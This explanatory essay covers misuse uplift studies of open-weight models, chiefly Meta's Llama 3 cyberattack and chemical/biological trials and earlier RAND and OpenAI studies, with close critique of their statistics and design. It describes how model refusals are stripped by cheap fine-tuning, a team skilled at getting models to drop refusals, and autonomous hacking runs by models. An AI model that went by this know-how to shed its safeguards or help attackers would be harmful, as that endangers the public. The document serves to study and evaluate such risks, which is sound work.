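# Misuse uplift studies run by developers of open-weight models: Llama 3, gpt-oss and their successors

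## What misuse uplift studies measure and how the first ones were built

A misuse uplift study estimates how much an AI model would help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning a chemical or biological attack, beyond what they could do without it. These studies cover many kinds of model but matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model itself for anyone to keep. Meta ran two trials with human participants for its Llama 3 405B model in July 2024, and in August 2025 OpenAI tested a version of its gpt-oss model that it had deliberately trained for misuse. Most of the design of these studies comes from a few experiments in 2023 and early 2024.

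A language model produces text by running the user's words through billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on vast amounts of text. Users of an open-weight model can download its weights, run them on their own computers and change them, whereas ChatGPT users send requests to OpenAI's computers and the weights stay with the company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data private or the licence forbids certain uses.

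A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor what users ask, block an account or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can ask a hosting site to take the file down, but copies already downloaded still work, and people can share them. The developer also cannot see what happens on private machines, and a licence clause restrains only users who choose to obey it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and the weights soon leaked. Users can also fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on new examples, to make it answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than the original training.

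The developer therefore has to decide whether to release the model before knowing how people will use it, because it can't take the model back if it adds something dangerous. If the model can explain a dangerous procedure, but a quick web search or last year's open-weight model gives the same explanation, withholding the new model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. According to Kapoor and colleagues, these include research that needs access to the weights, more competition, and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own hardware.

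### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance on a harmful task that is due to the model. As a formula:

uplift = performance with the model and all other tools − performance with all other tools alone

A human uplift trial is an experiment that compares how people do a task with an AI model and how other people (or the same people) do it without the model. A furniture shop could test its assembly video in the same way. Suppose 18 of 20 customers who watch the video succeed in assembling a wardrobe, and 16 of another 20 succeed with only the printed leaflet. The video's uplift is the difference, two customers in 20, not 18. The customers with only the leaflet are the control group, people who do the same task under the same conditions without the thing being tested. The shop should assign customers to the groups at random, because otherwise the handier ones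 might all choose the leaflet.

With groups this small, luck could easily produce a gap of two in 20, and a statistician would report no statistically significant difference. This is a null finding, and it does not prove that the video is useless. The shop needs to know the statistical power of its test, the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the video raises the success rate from 80% to 90%. A test with 20 customers in each group will detect that improvement about one time in seven at best. To detect it four times in five, the usual target, the shop would need roughly 200 customers in each group. None of the early misuse studies had groups close to that size.

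The choice of baseline matters as much as the sample. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools, including models already released, make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model's capabilities, whatever else is available. A model can carry a high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk, for instance if another model with the same abilities came out a month earlier. When releases follow one another quickly, looking only at marginal risk can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over its predecessor, no single release looks serious, but together they raise the chance by ten points.

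Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the result of a trial with the ordinary product reflects both the model's ability and how strongly it refuses. To measure ability alone, researchers use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse. This is the natural version to test for open-weight models, since outsiders can make one themselves.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also use proxy benchmarks. These test a model on harmless or partial tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory methods, and developers use the score as a proxy for a dangerous ability. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model in an afternoon. But a benchmark usually has no human users or control group, so its score does not measure uplift.

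### A modified Llama 2, and no control group

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, including a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. Within two days, users had published an "uncensored" version of one of the smaller models. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports this episode and examines what such modification would mean for biological weapons, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers worked mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

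The team used Llama 2 to stand in for a future model with perfect safeguards. Llama 2's safeguards were far from perfect, but they held against blunt requests. If participants stated murderous intentions in every prompt, the original Llama 2 would therefore behave roughly as a perfectly guarded model would, and a copy without safeguards would show how such a model behaves once someone has trained its safeguards away. The team called the original "Base". For the other version, "Spicy", they took a copy that outside developers had already tuned not to refuse and trained it a little further on published virology papers.

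Seventeen people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, took part in a hackathon. Each played a bioterrorist trying to obtain the reconstructed 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because it has a terrible history but would make a poor weapon today. Modern flu strains descend from it, so populations have immunity, and the team estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread. Participants questioned both versions side by side for one to three hours and could search the web to follow up on what the models suggested. The team then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need.

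Base refused almost every openly malicious prompt, and Spicy nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant reported that Spicy was much more helpful. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one participant came very close. The virology training, which cost about $20, made no noticeable difference. Removing the refusals cost about $200, whereas Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million.

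This is good evidence that refusals do not survive the release of weights, but it does not show uplift, because nobody in the experiment worked with the web alone. A participant who learned something from Spicy might have learned it from a search engine in the same afternoon. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They did not claim that a chatbot supplies otherwise unattainable information, only that it makes information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. That is plausible, but testing whether a chatbot is quicker and easier also requires a group searching without a model, which the hackathon lacked. Some of the team's observations even point the other way. False statements from the models wasted a considerable amount of the participants' time. The researchers found that Spicy could lead a user along the easiest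 route in about half an hour, but only if the user could recognise the wrong answers, which a novice cannot do.

They concluded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point at which open release does more harm than good, but that future models would. The experiment supports only the premise about safeguards; the rest is extrapolation from past progress. The lasting contribution was testing the model as an attacker would modify it. OpenAI took the same idea much further two years later with its "malicious fine-tuning" of gpt-oss.

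### The internet-only control group

RAND, an American policy research organisation, supplied the missing comparison in January 2024. Its study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), recruited 12 teams of three to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. A typical team combined a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. The attackers in the four scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023, labelled LLM A and LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member, to produce a written plan.

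Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility and the security experts operational feasibility. They scored separately, met to discuss their disagreements, and then scored again. The researchers combined the results into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

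This is the geometric mean, so a high score only partly makes up for a low one. A plan with scores of 4 and 9 gets 6.0, while the ordinary average would be 6.5.

| Condition | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
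| Both LLM groups together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of the differences here comes close to that threshold. No plan, with or without a model, scored in the range labelled satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. The figure of 1.0 slightly overstates the study's sensitivity. Their published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a measured gap has to reach about 1.0 to be significant, and a true effect of exactly that size would produce such a gap only half the time. The same standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2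 to +0.8, so the data are compatible with the model having made plans distinctly worse or somewhat better. An improvement of 0.8 would have raised the average plan to about 4.3, still in the band labelled problematic.

Differences between teams were much larger than any effect of the models. The researchers added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting models to drop their refusals, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. The chat logs showed that the team owed this to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its plan was also scored by fewer experts, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

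For someone deciding about open weights, the study's larger limitation is that its models had their safeguards in place. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to Google. LLM B answered more, but its users lost time getting it to answer and checking what it said. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined fine-tuned models or models without guardrails, so their null finding is about guarded chatbots. The public summary went further than that. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that RAND's headline conclusion, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, may overstate a study that looked only at the ability to produce a plan. The report is more careful in its closing pages, where Mouton and colleagues concede that the results "do not and could not disprove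 the existence of risk".

OpenAI closed part of this gap within weeks. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), it recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4, then its main model. Experts with GPT-4 access used a helpful-only research version, which answered dangerous questions without refusing, while students used the standard version. Participants were also taught how to get good answers from a model. This is a form of elicitation, the use of training, tools and prompting to bring out the most a model can do on a test.

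Each participant worked through five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the scoring rubrics. Its graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on ten-point scales, without knowing which had been written with a model's help. The researchers also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found the work.

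With GPT-4, the experts' mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI noted that some of the gain in completeness may occur only because language models write at length, while people working from web pages leave out details they found. Time and perceived difficulty did not change.

None of these differences was statistically significant, but that result depended on the statistical method. A researcher who makes twenty comparisons at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the model has no effect. Because the researchers compared several measures across several tasks, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This sets a much stricter threshold for each comparison and reduces the study's power to detect real effects. In a footnote, they added that the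 difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested it alone, without the correction. They also questioned whether the convention of keeping false alarms rare suits a study meant to warn of dangerous models, where a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", which suggests more than none, and acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

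Experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as students, but the study cannot separate two possible explanations. Experts may ask better questions and notice wrong answers. They were also the only participants with the unrestricted model, while students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around refusals. Separating these effects would have required a group of students with the unrestricted model, which OpenAI limited to vetted experts for security reasons.

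Two observations from the study are relevant to every later one. First, the researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected, including step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice. Such material raises the control group's scores, which leaves less room for uplift. Its availability also suggests that a lack of laboratory access and practical skill holds attackers back more than a lack of information does, though the study tested neither access nor skill. Second, the researchers had no agreed answer to how much uplift would be dangerous. They tried a score of 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern, and more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant. The result was soon out of date as a description of the company's models. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors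 of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk classification for biology.

OpenAI's researchers could name only one earlier study, RAND's, that had compared a language model with existing resources. Meta had therefore released Llama 2 with trained refusals but no published comparison of this kind. It ran one for Llama 3 in its chemical and biological trial of July 2024. As in the RAND study, teams wrote attack plans for experts to score, and a control group had only the internet.

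### Whose burden, and which baseline

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned the logic of the control group into a general framework for judging open releases. The 25 authors came mostly from universities and civil society. One worked at Meta, and others at companies with a stake in open software such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
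2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published analyses, one for each kind of misuse, against these steps and found six of them incomplete. For biosecurity, they checked the Llama 2 hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues. They judged that it identified the threat clearly and discussed existing defences in part, but left out the other four steps, most importantly a comparison with information already on the internet. They stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open models add risk.

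They also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated tools that find weaknesses in software, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. This judgement rested on their stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that rising capability would not upset the balance between attack and defence. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, where there were documented victims and no good defence, so the framework does not always support release.

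It does put the burden of proof on those who claim a danger, which makes the weakness of the early trials matter. Kapoor and colleagues cite the RAND and OpenAI studies for the statement that language models do "not significantly increase" access to information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet. That is correct in the statistical sense, but neither study had the power to show that models hardly increase access at all, and OpenAI's researchers interpreted their own results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts. Someone who puts the burden of proof on the developer, because no one can recall the weights, could take the same two studies as a reason to run larger ones before releasing anything.

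The framework was not meant as a rule for deciding whether to release a model. It has no procedure for weighing benefits against risks, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst, who can compare an open model with the web, with closed models whose safeguards are themselves imperfect, or with open models people have already downloaded. Two developers with identical test results can therefore report different marginal risks.

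## Meta's cyberattack trial with Llama 3 405B, July 2024

Meta's cyberattack trial tested whether Llama 3 405B, the largest model in its new open-weight family, helps people break into computers more than searching the open web does. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported the trial on 23 July 2024, as Meta released the weights, along with tests of seven other security risks. Meta's general technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers the trial in one paragraph.

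All 62 participants were Meta employees. Of the 141 people who volunteered, 97 met the conditions, such as being able to use a Linux terminal, and 62 finished both parts. Half were experts, with a background such as professional penetration testing (attacking a client's systems to find their weaknesses), hacking competitions or hacking certificates. The other 31 had technical jobs but no such background. Wan and colleagues call them novices, although many would-be attackers have less technical experience.

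Each participant attacked two practice computers on Hack The Box, an online service for hacking exercises. The trial was a variant of the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a hacking exercise solved by finding a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Here the goal was full control of the computer, which the researchers divided into four phases:

1. Network reconnaissance: finding out which services the target runs.
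2. Vulnerability identification: finding a weakness that offers a way in.
3. Exploitation: getting in and running commands as an ordinary user.
4. Privilege escalation: gaining an administrator's rights.

Participants first had one hour to attack one of two computers, using search engines but no language model. After a five-to-ten-minute break, they had an hour to attack the other, using search engines and Llama 3 405B. The model ran in a chat window and had no access to either computer, so participants copied text back and forth. They timed their own progress. The study's lead then checked the terminal records and removed any phase that did not meet the criteria.

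| Result | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed without the model | 32 | – |
| Phases completed with the model | 39 | – |
| Change in phases completed | +22% | −6% |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The 31 novices could have completed four phases each per hour, or 124 in total, and their average rose from about 1.0 phase per person to about 1.3. None of them gained full control of a computer in either hour. The time savings cover only people who completed the same phase in both hours, so the experts could be slightly faster per phase and still complete fewer phases.

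Novices liked the model more than these results would suggest. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that they learned faster with it, and 22 found the work less mentally tiring. The drop in mental effort was the only survey result that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Experts had mixed opinions, and one was glad to learn that "the AI is as bad as I am" at such exercises. Participants' opinions of the model correlated only weakly with how much time it had saved them, with correlations below 0.2.

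### The model always came second

Wan and colleagues randomised which computer each participant attacked first. This prevents a difference in difficulty between the two computers from distorting the result. But they did not vary the order of the two conditions, so nobody had the model in the first hour. The trial therefore measured a sum:

second hour − first hour = effect of the model + effect of coming second

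Practice would improve results in the second hour, when participants had the model, because they had already spent an hour using the same tools on the same kind of task and were still warmed up after the short break. The researchers chose computers that call for different attacks, so participants probably couldn't reuse a specific trick, but their general familiarity would still help. Any gain from practice makes the model look more useful than it was.

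Other factors, by contrast, make the model look less useful than it was. Some early sessions ran over their scheduled two and a half hours, and participants who were tired or had a meeting to get to may have rushed the second part. One participant also lost time waiting for the chatbot to finish its long answers, thinking the researchers would want the complete text.

The trial cannot show whether learning or fatigue had the stronger effect. Even if the model had no effect, novices would probably do better in the second hour because they have a lot to learn from an hour of hacking. Experts would learn little and might tire, so they could do slightly worse. The table shows this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the model helped novices and distracted experts. In their appendix, Wan and colleagues accept that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the novices' gain came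 from the model, chance or some unmeasured bias. In the main text they are less careful and call the uplift "negligible" for both groups.

A control group of novices working both hours without the model would have solved the problem. The uplift would then be the model group's change minus the control group's. If the control group had also gone from 32 phases to 39, the uplift would be zero. If practice had added nothing and tiredness had cut the control group's total from 32 to 28, the uplift would be 11 phases, more than the seven in Meta's table.

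Giving half of the participants the model in the first hour would have been cheaper, but they would have carried what they learned from it into the hour without it, raising the baseline and hiding some of the uplift. RAND avoided both problems in a later trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) by using separate groups, with half of the 157 participants having no access to AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial.

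### How large an effect the trial could detect

Even if the order had made no difference, the trial was small. Its statistical power can be worked out from the change in each person's score between the first hour and the second. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these changes, a measure of how much they vary from person to person. The average of 31 changes then has a standard error of

*s* / √31

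The result is significant at the 5% level if the average change is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. As in the RAND study, a true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time. To pass four times in five, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

smallest effect detected with 80% power = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / √31 = 2.8 × *s* / 5.57 ≈ 0.5 *s*

The trial could therefore reliably detect only an effect of at least half a standard deviation. Wan and colleagues did not publish the standard deviation, *s*. If it was one phase, the model would have had to add half a phase per novice for the trial to detect the effect reliably, which would have raised the novices' total by roughly 50%, from 32 to about 48. The actual increase was seven phases. On the same assumption, a trial of this size would detect a true increase of seven phases only about one time in four,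 and Meta would have needed about 150 novices to detect it four times in five.

The published figures allow a second estimate that does not depend on *s*. Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly people complete phases in the two conditions and allows for phases still unfinished when the hour ended. The test's precision depends mainly on the number of phases completed, and novices completed 71 over both hours. By a standard approximation, the logarithm of the ratio between their speeds with and without the model has a standard error of 2/√71, or about 0.24. Combined with the p-value of 0.34, this implies that novices completed phases about 1.25 times as fast with the model, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.0. The estimate is rough because it treats all phases as independent, although several come from the same person. Even so, the trial rules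 out little, since its data are consistent with the model slowing novices down by a fifth or doubling their speed.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their summary of the trial's limitations, where they mention the large variation in success rates and possible confounding variables, "meaning only large effect sizes can be detected". They also write that the sample was smaller than they wanted because they had too few supervisors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts. A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty from variation, but it would not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the second hour if all the novices worked in the same order.

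*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that reports make clear what an uplift experiment has enough power to detect. "Only large effects" partly meets this recommendation, but readers cannot tell whether a large effect means a 20% or a 100% improvement.

Small trials can detect an effect if it is large and the researchers take enough measurements. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a later study of newer models, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with code assistance got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The interval excludes zero but is too wide to distinguish a slight benefit from a large one.

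### A null finding and evidence of no effect

Meta's null result for novices is compatible with both no effect and a worrying one. Meta would have needed an equivalence test to show that the model makes no important difference.

In an equivalence test, researchers must choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider harmless, before they see the data. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A small sample makes it easy to find no significant difference in an ordinary test, but it also gives a wide interval, which makes equivalence hard to claim. Researchers who want to show that there is no important difference therefore have an incentive to run a larger study. For a decision about releasing weights, only the upper limit matters, because slowing attackers down is not a reason to withhold a model.

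On the rough estimate above, the upper limit for novices is a speed ratio of about 1.85, if the researchers accept a 5% risk of wrongly calling the model harmless. Meta could therefore have passed such a test only by declaring in advance that making novices 85% faster would be acceptable. If the model truly had no effect, a trial with an 80% chance of ruling out a 25% improvement would need about 500 completed phases, seven times as many as the novices managed. It would need more than 200 novices and a design that removed the effect of coming second.

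Wan and colleagues did not name a margin. Statistics cannot determine the margin, because it depends on how much harm a faster novice would do. A company that names one also commits itself to a result that would count against release.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a shorter account that makes the finding look firmer. It reports that novices and experts "demonstrated insignificant uplift" and leaves out the 22%, the p-values and all the limitations. Without the word "statistically", many readers will take "insignificant" to mean "unimportant". VentureBeat's *Top five strategies from Meta's CyberSecEval 3 to combat weaponized LLMs* went further, presenting the lack of statistically significant uplift as confirmation that models still need a lot of human oversight, which the trial did not test.

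None of the 31 novices took full control of a computer with the model's help, a result that does not depend on comparing the two hours. If the true success rate for such people were above about 9%, the chance of seeing 31 failures in a row would be less than 5%. This is reasonably good evidence that chat access to Llama 3 405B did not turn ordinary technical staff into competent hackers within an hour, even on exercises that users mostly placed in the three easiest of Hack The Box's ten difficulty categories. Practice in the first hour should only have helped them. Real attackers, however, can spend weeks on a target.

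The exercises were easy, so the experts may have had little room to improve. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) explains that if most people in a control group can already complete a task, an experiment cannot find uplift even when it exists. Wan and colleagues note that results on harder exercises could differ.

### Which model, and which data

Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so it matters whether participants had a helpful-only model. Wan and colleagues write that they used an "unmoderated" Llama 3 405B, but they don't define the word. For a separate test of phishing messages, they used "helpful-only" versions so that safety training would not affect the result. "Unmoderated" may mean the same thing, or it may mean the ordinary model, still trained to refuse, but without Llama Guard, a separate filter that Meta offers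 for blocking harmful requests and answers.

The first reading is more likely, because the researchers list many limitations of the trial, even one participant's reluctance to interrupt the chatbot, but do not include refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not settle the question, since it refers only to "Llama 3 405B". The second reading would matter because, in another of the researchers' tests, the ordinary Llama 3 models refused more often when asked about severe steps such as privilege escalation than about network reconnaissance. If participants had this version, refusals would have been most common in the fourth phase, which no novice completed.

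It is also unclear how much participants used the model. Wan and colleagues write in the main text that they encouraged people to use it, but in the appendix that they gave no guidance on how much to use it. If some participants barely used it, the average understates how much the model can help someone who relies on it.

Individual results would help with some of these questions. Meta released the automated parts of *CYBERSECEVAL 3* for anyone to run, but not the manual work, such as the human trial. The paper gives the trial's group totals, completion curves and survey counts, but not each participant's phases and times. Outsiders need these to calculate *s*, compare each person's first hour with their second or run a proper equivalence test, and an anonymised table with one row for each of the 62 participants would be enough.

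### The autonomous attack runs

Wan and colleagues also tested whether a model could carry out an attack by itself. In each run, a model controlled a Linux computer on an isolated network and tried to attack a Windows server that the researchers had set up with known weaknesses. The model wrote a command, received the output and wrote the next command, for 100 rounds. Its instructions included a short list of leaked passwords, one of which worked on the server. The researchers then compared the transcripts with a list of steps that ransomware groups typically take.

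The trial had 85 runs across four models: 23 with Llama 3 405B, 20 with the smaller Llama 3 70B, 22 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and 20 with Qwen2 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta's two papers report these runs differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts only the 43 Llama runs. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* gives the total of 85 straight after describing tests of the two Llama models, which could suggest that all the runs were theirs, and identifies the GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2 72B runs only in its appendix.

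The Llama models were good at finding open ports and running services, but every attempt at exploitation failed, and neither model kept access to the server or did any damage. Llama 3 70B completed more than half of the simplest steps. Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo each completed several steps of medium difficulty, such as moving data around the network, but none of the four models completed any of the most dangerous ones. Language models scored the results, and the researchers found that one of these judges sometimes recorded a success that had not happened. Such errors make the models look more capable, so they do not weaken the finding that the attacks failed.

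Wan and colleagues concluded that the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 was low. Their limited efforts to elicit the model's full abilities weaken this conclusion. They tried three versions of the instructions and kept the best, but they did not use prompting methods that make a model reason step by step or plan ahead. They also did not give it extra tools, let it look things up in a document collection or fine-tune it for hacking. They acknowledge that skilled users who do these things might succeed where their set-up failed.

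Their paper also cites Naptime, a Google project that gave models better tools for finding software flaws and achieved scores up to 20 times higher on the previous version of Meta's benchmark. That was a different task, so the same gain cannot be assumed for the attack runs. But if tools can make so much difference, a test without them cannot show the worst that people could do with downloaded weights.

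The limit of 100 rounds may also have reduced the models' performance. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks of up to 32 steps. Performance rose steadily each time AISI multiplied the computing power a model could use during the attack, with no observed plateau.

Newer models have since shown far more hacking ability than Meta saw in its trial. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands itself, on the hacking challenges from RAND's human trial. With two of Anthropic's models from early 2026 and simple instructions, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants with chatbots from 2025 had almost never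 solved the harder ones. A trial in which people copy text to and from a chat window can therefore miss most of the danger once a model can act by itself, though this does not mean that Llama 3 405B could have matched these results with better tools.

### Outside criticism and Meta's reply

The most direct criticism came soon after the release from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that Meta's null findings count only if the testers had a version of the model without safeguards, "and even then only partially". He wrote that developers of open-weight models have to test what people will be able to make from the weights, including fine-tuned versions and versions with added tools. He put the chance that the model was safe enough at more than 99%, but he based this on what people already knew about models of similar ability and thought Meta's tests would probably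 have missed a danger if there had been one.

He was responding to the general Llama 3 report, which does not mention that the model was unmoderated. If "unmoderated" meant "helpful-only", Meta had met his first condition. His second objection still applies, because Wan and colleagues did not fine-tune the model for hacking or give it additional tools in either the human trial or the autonomous runs.

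Academic criticism was mostly about things other than the human trial. *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, focused on how Meta's benchmarks detect insecure code, which has no bearing on the trial.

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, pointed out on social media that his group could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50, and that Meta could never undo the release of the larger model. Joshua Saxe, a co-author of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, replied that he respected these concerns and that Meta had shown its work by publishing the paper and its security tests. His reply, as thezvi quotes it, did not address the design of the human trial, the part of that work that outsiders cannot download and rerun.

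## Meta's chemical and biological attack-planning trial, July 2024

Meta's second human trial tested whether Llama 3 helps people plan a chemical or biological attack better than the internet alone does. Separate groups worked with and without the model, and nobody had an hour's practice first, so the trial avoided the main flaw of the cyberattack trial. But Meta published much less about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the trial in five paragraphs, reports no scores, and does not refer readers to a longer account.

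Participants worked in pairs, and each pair had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Each plan covered how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent. Meta wanted detailed plans that dealt with obstacles such as restricted materials, laboratory procedure and the need for secrecy. Low-skill pairs had no formal training, and moderate-skill pairs had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The results therefore do not apply to trained specialists, who gained more accuracy from GPT-4 than students did in OpenAI's study.

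The control pairs had only the internet. The other pairs also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, read PDF files and run code. The model used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. Meta filled the collection with hundreds of scientific papers found by keyword search.

This was more serious elicitation than in the cyberattack trial, where participants had only a chat window. It also gave the model pairs a ready-made library, which the control pairs would have had to assemble themselves. If the model pairs had done better, Meta could not have told whether the model or the library was responsible. Because they did not do significantly better, the library makes the null finding slightly stronger.

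Each pair had six hours, or 12 hours of working time between them, while each of RAND's three-person teams had up to 240 hours. Such a short limit can exaggerate uplift, because a tool that saves time helps most when time is scarce. It can also hide uplift if people need longer to learn the tool. In a later trial of computer-based biology tasks, Scale AI found that novices with language models often gained a larger advantage the longer they spent on a task.

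Meta says it assigned each pair to one of two conditions, but does not say whether the assignment was random. Still, the trial had a control group, which many company tests lack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) criticises internal assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on experts' qualitative judgements, without a control group, randomisation or a statistical threshold set in advance.

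### How the experts scored the plans

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each of the four stages for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. They then reconciled their scores in a Delphi process, in which experts judge separately, learn how the others judged and why, and then revise their judgements, sometimes over several rounds. The exchange is often anonymous to limit the influence of senior or forceful members.

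A Delphi process reduces disagreement between judges about the same plan but not the differences between pairs, so a trial needs many pairs even if its judges agree on every score. The process also does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Unlike OpenAI, Meta does not say whether its judges knew which pairs had used a model.

Meta combined the stage scores into one comprehensive score and did not publish the formula. The formula matters because an attack fails if any one stage fails. Suppose a pair's plan has a 50% chance of success at three of the stages and a 10% chance at the other. Its overall chance is

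0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.25%

If a model raises the chance of success at the weakest stage from 10% to 30%, the overall chance triples to 3.75%, but the average of the four stages rises only from 40% to 45%. If Meta averaged its scores this way, help at a single bottleneck could have greatly improved an attacker's chances while raising the comprehensive score only slightly.

### No significant uplift, in an unknown number of pairs

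Meta found no significant uplift when it compared all the pairs that had a model with the control pairs. It also found none when it analyzed the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. After checking the results with specialists, it concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of increasing the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

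The report does not give the number of pairs, their scores, the difference between the groups, a p-value or a confidence interval. Meta says that a preliminary study with "a robust power analysis" ensured that the sample was "sufficient for statistical analysis". But whether a sample is sufficient depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, and Meta did not publish that size, so readers cannot tell how small an effect the trial could have reliably detected.

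A hypothetical sample shows how much depends on this number. The power formula used for the cyberattack trial needs one change, because two separate groups each contribute uncertainty. With *n* pairs in each group and scores that have a standard deviation of *s*,

smallest effect detected with 80% power ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With 20 pairs per group, this comes to 0.9 *s*.

| Pairs per group | People in the whole trial | Smallest effect reliably detected |
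|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 20 | 80 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.4 |

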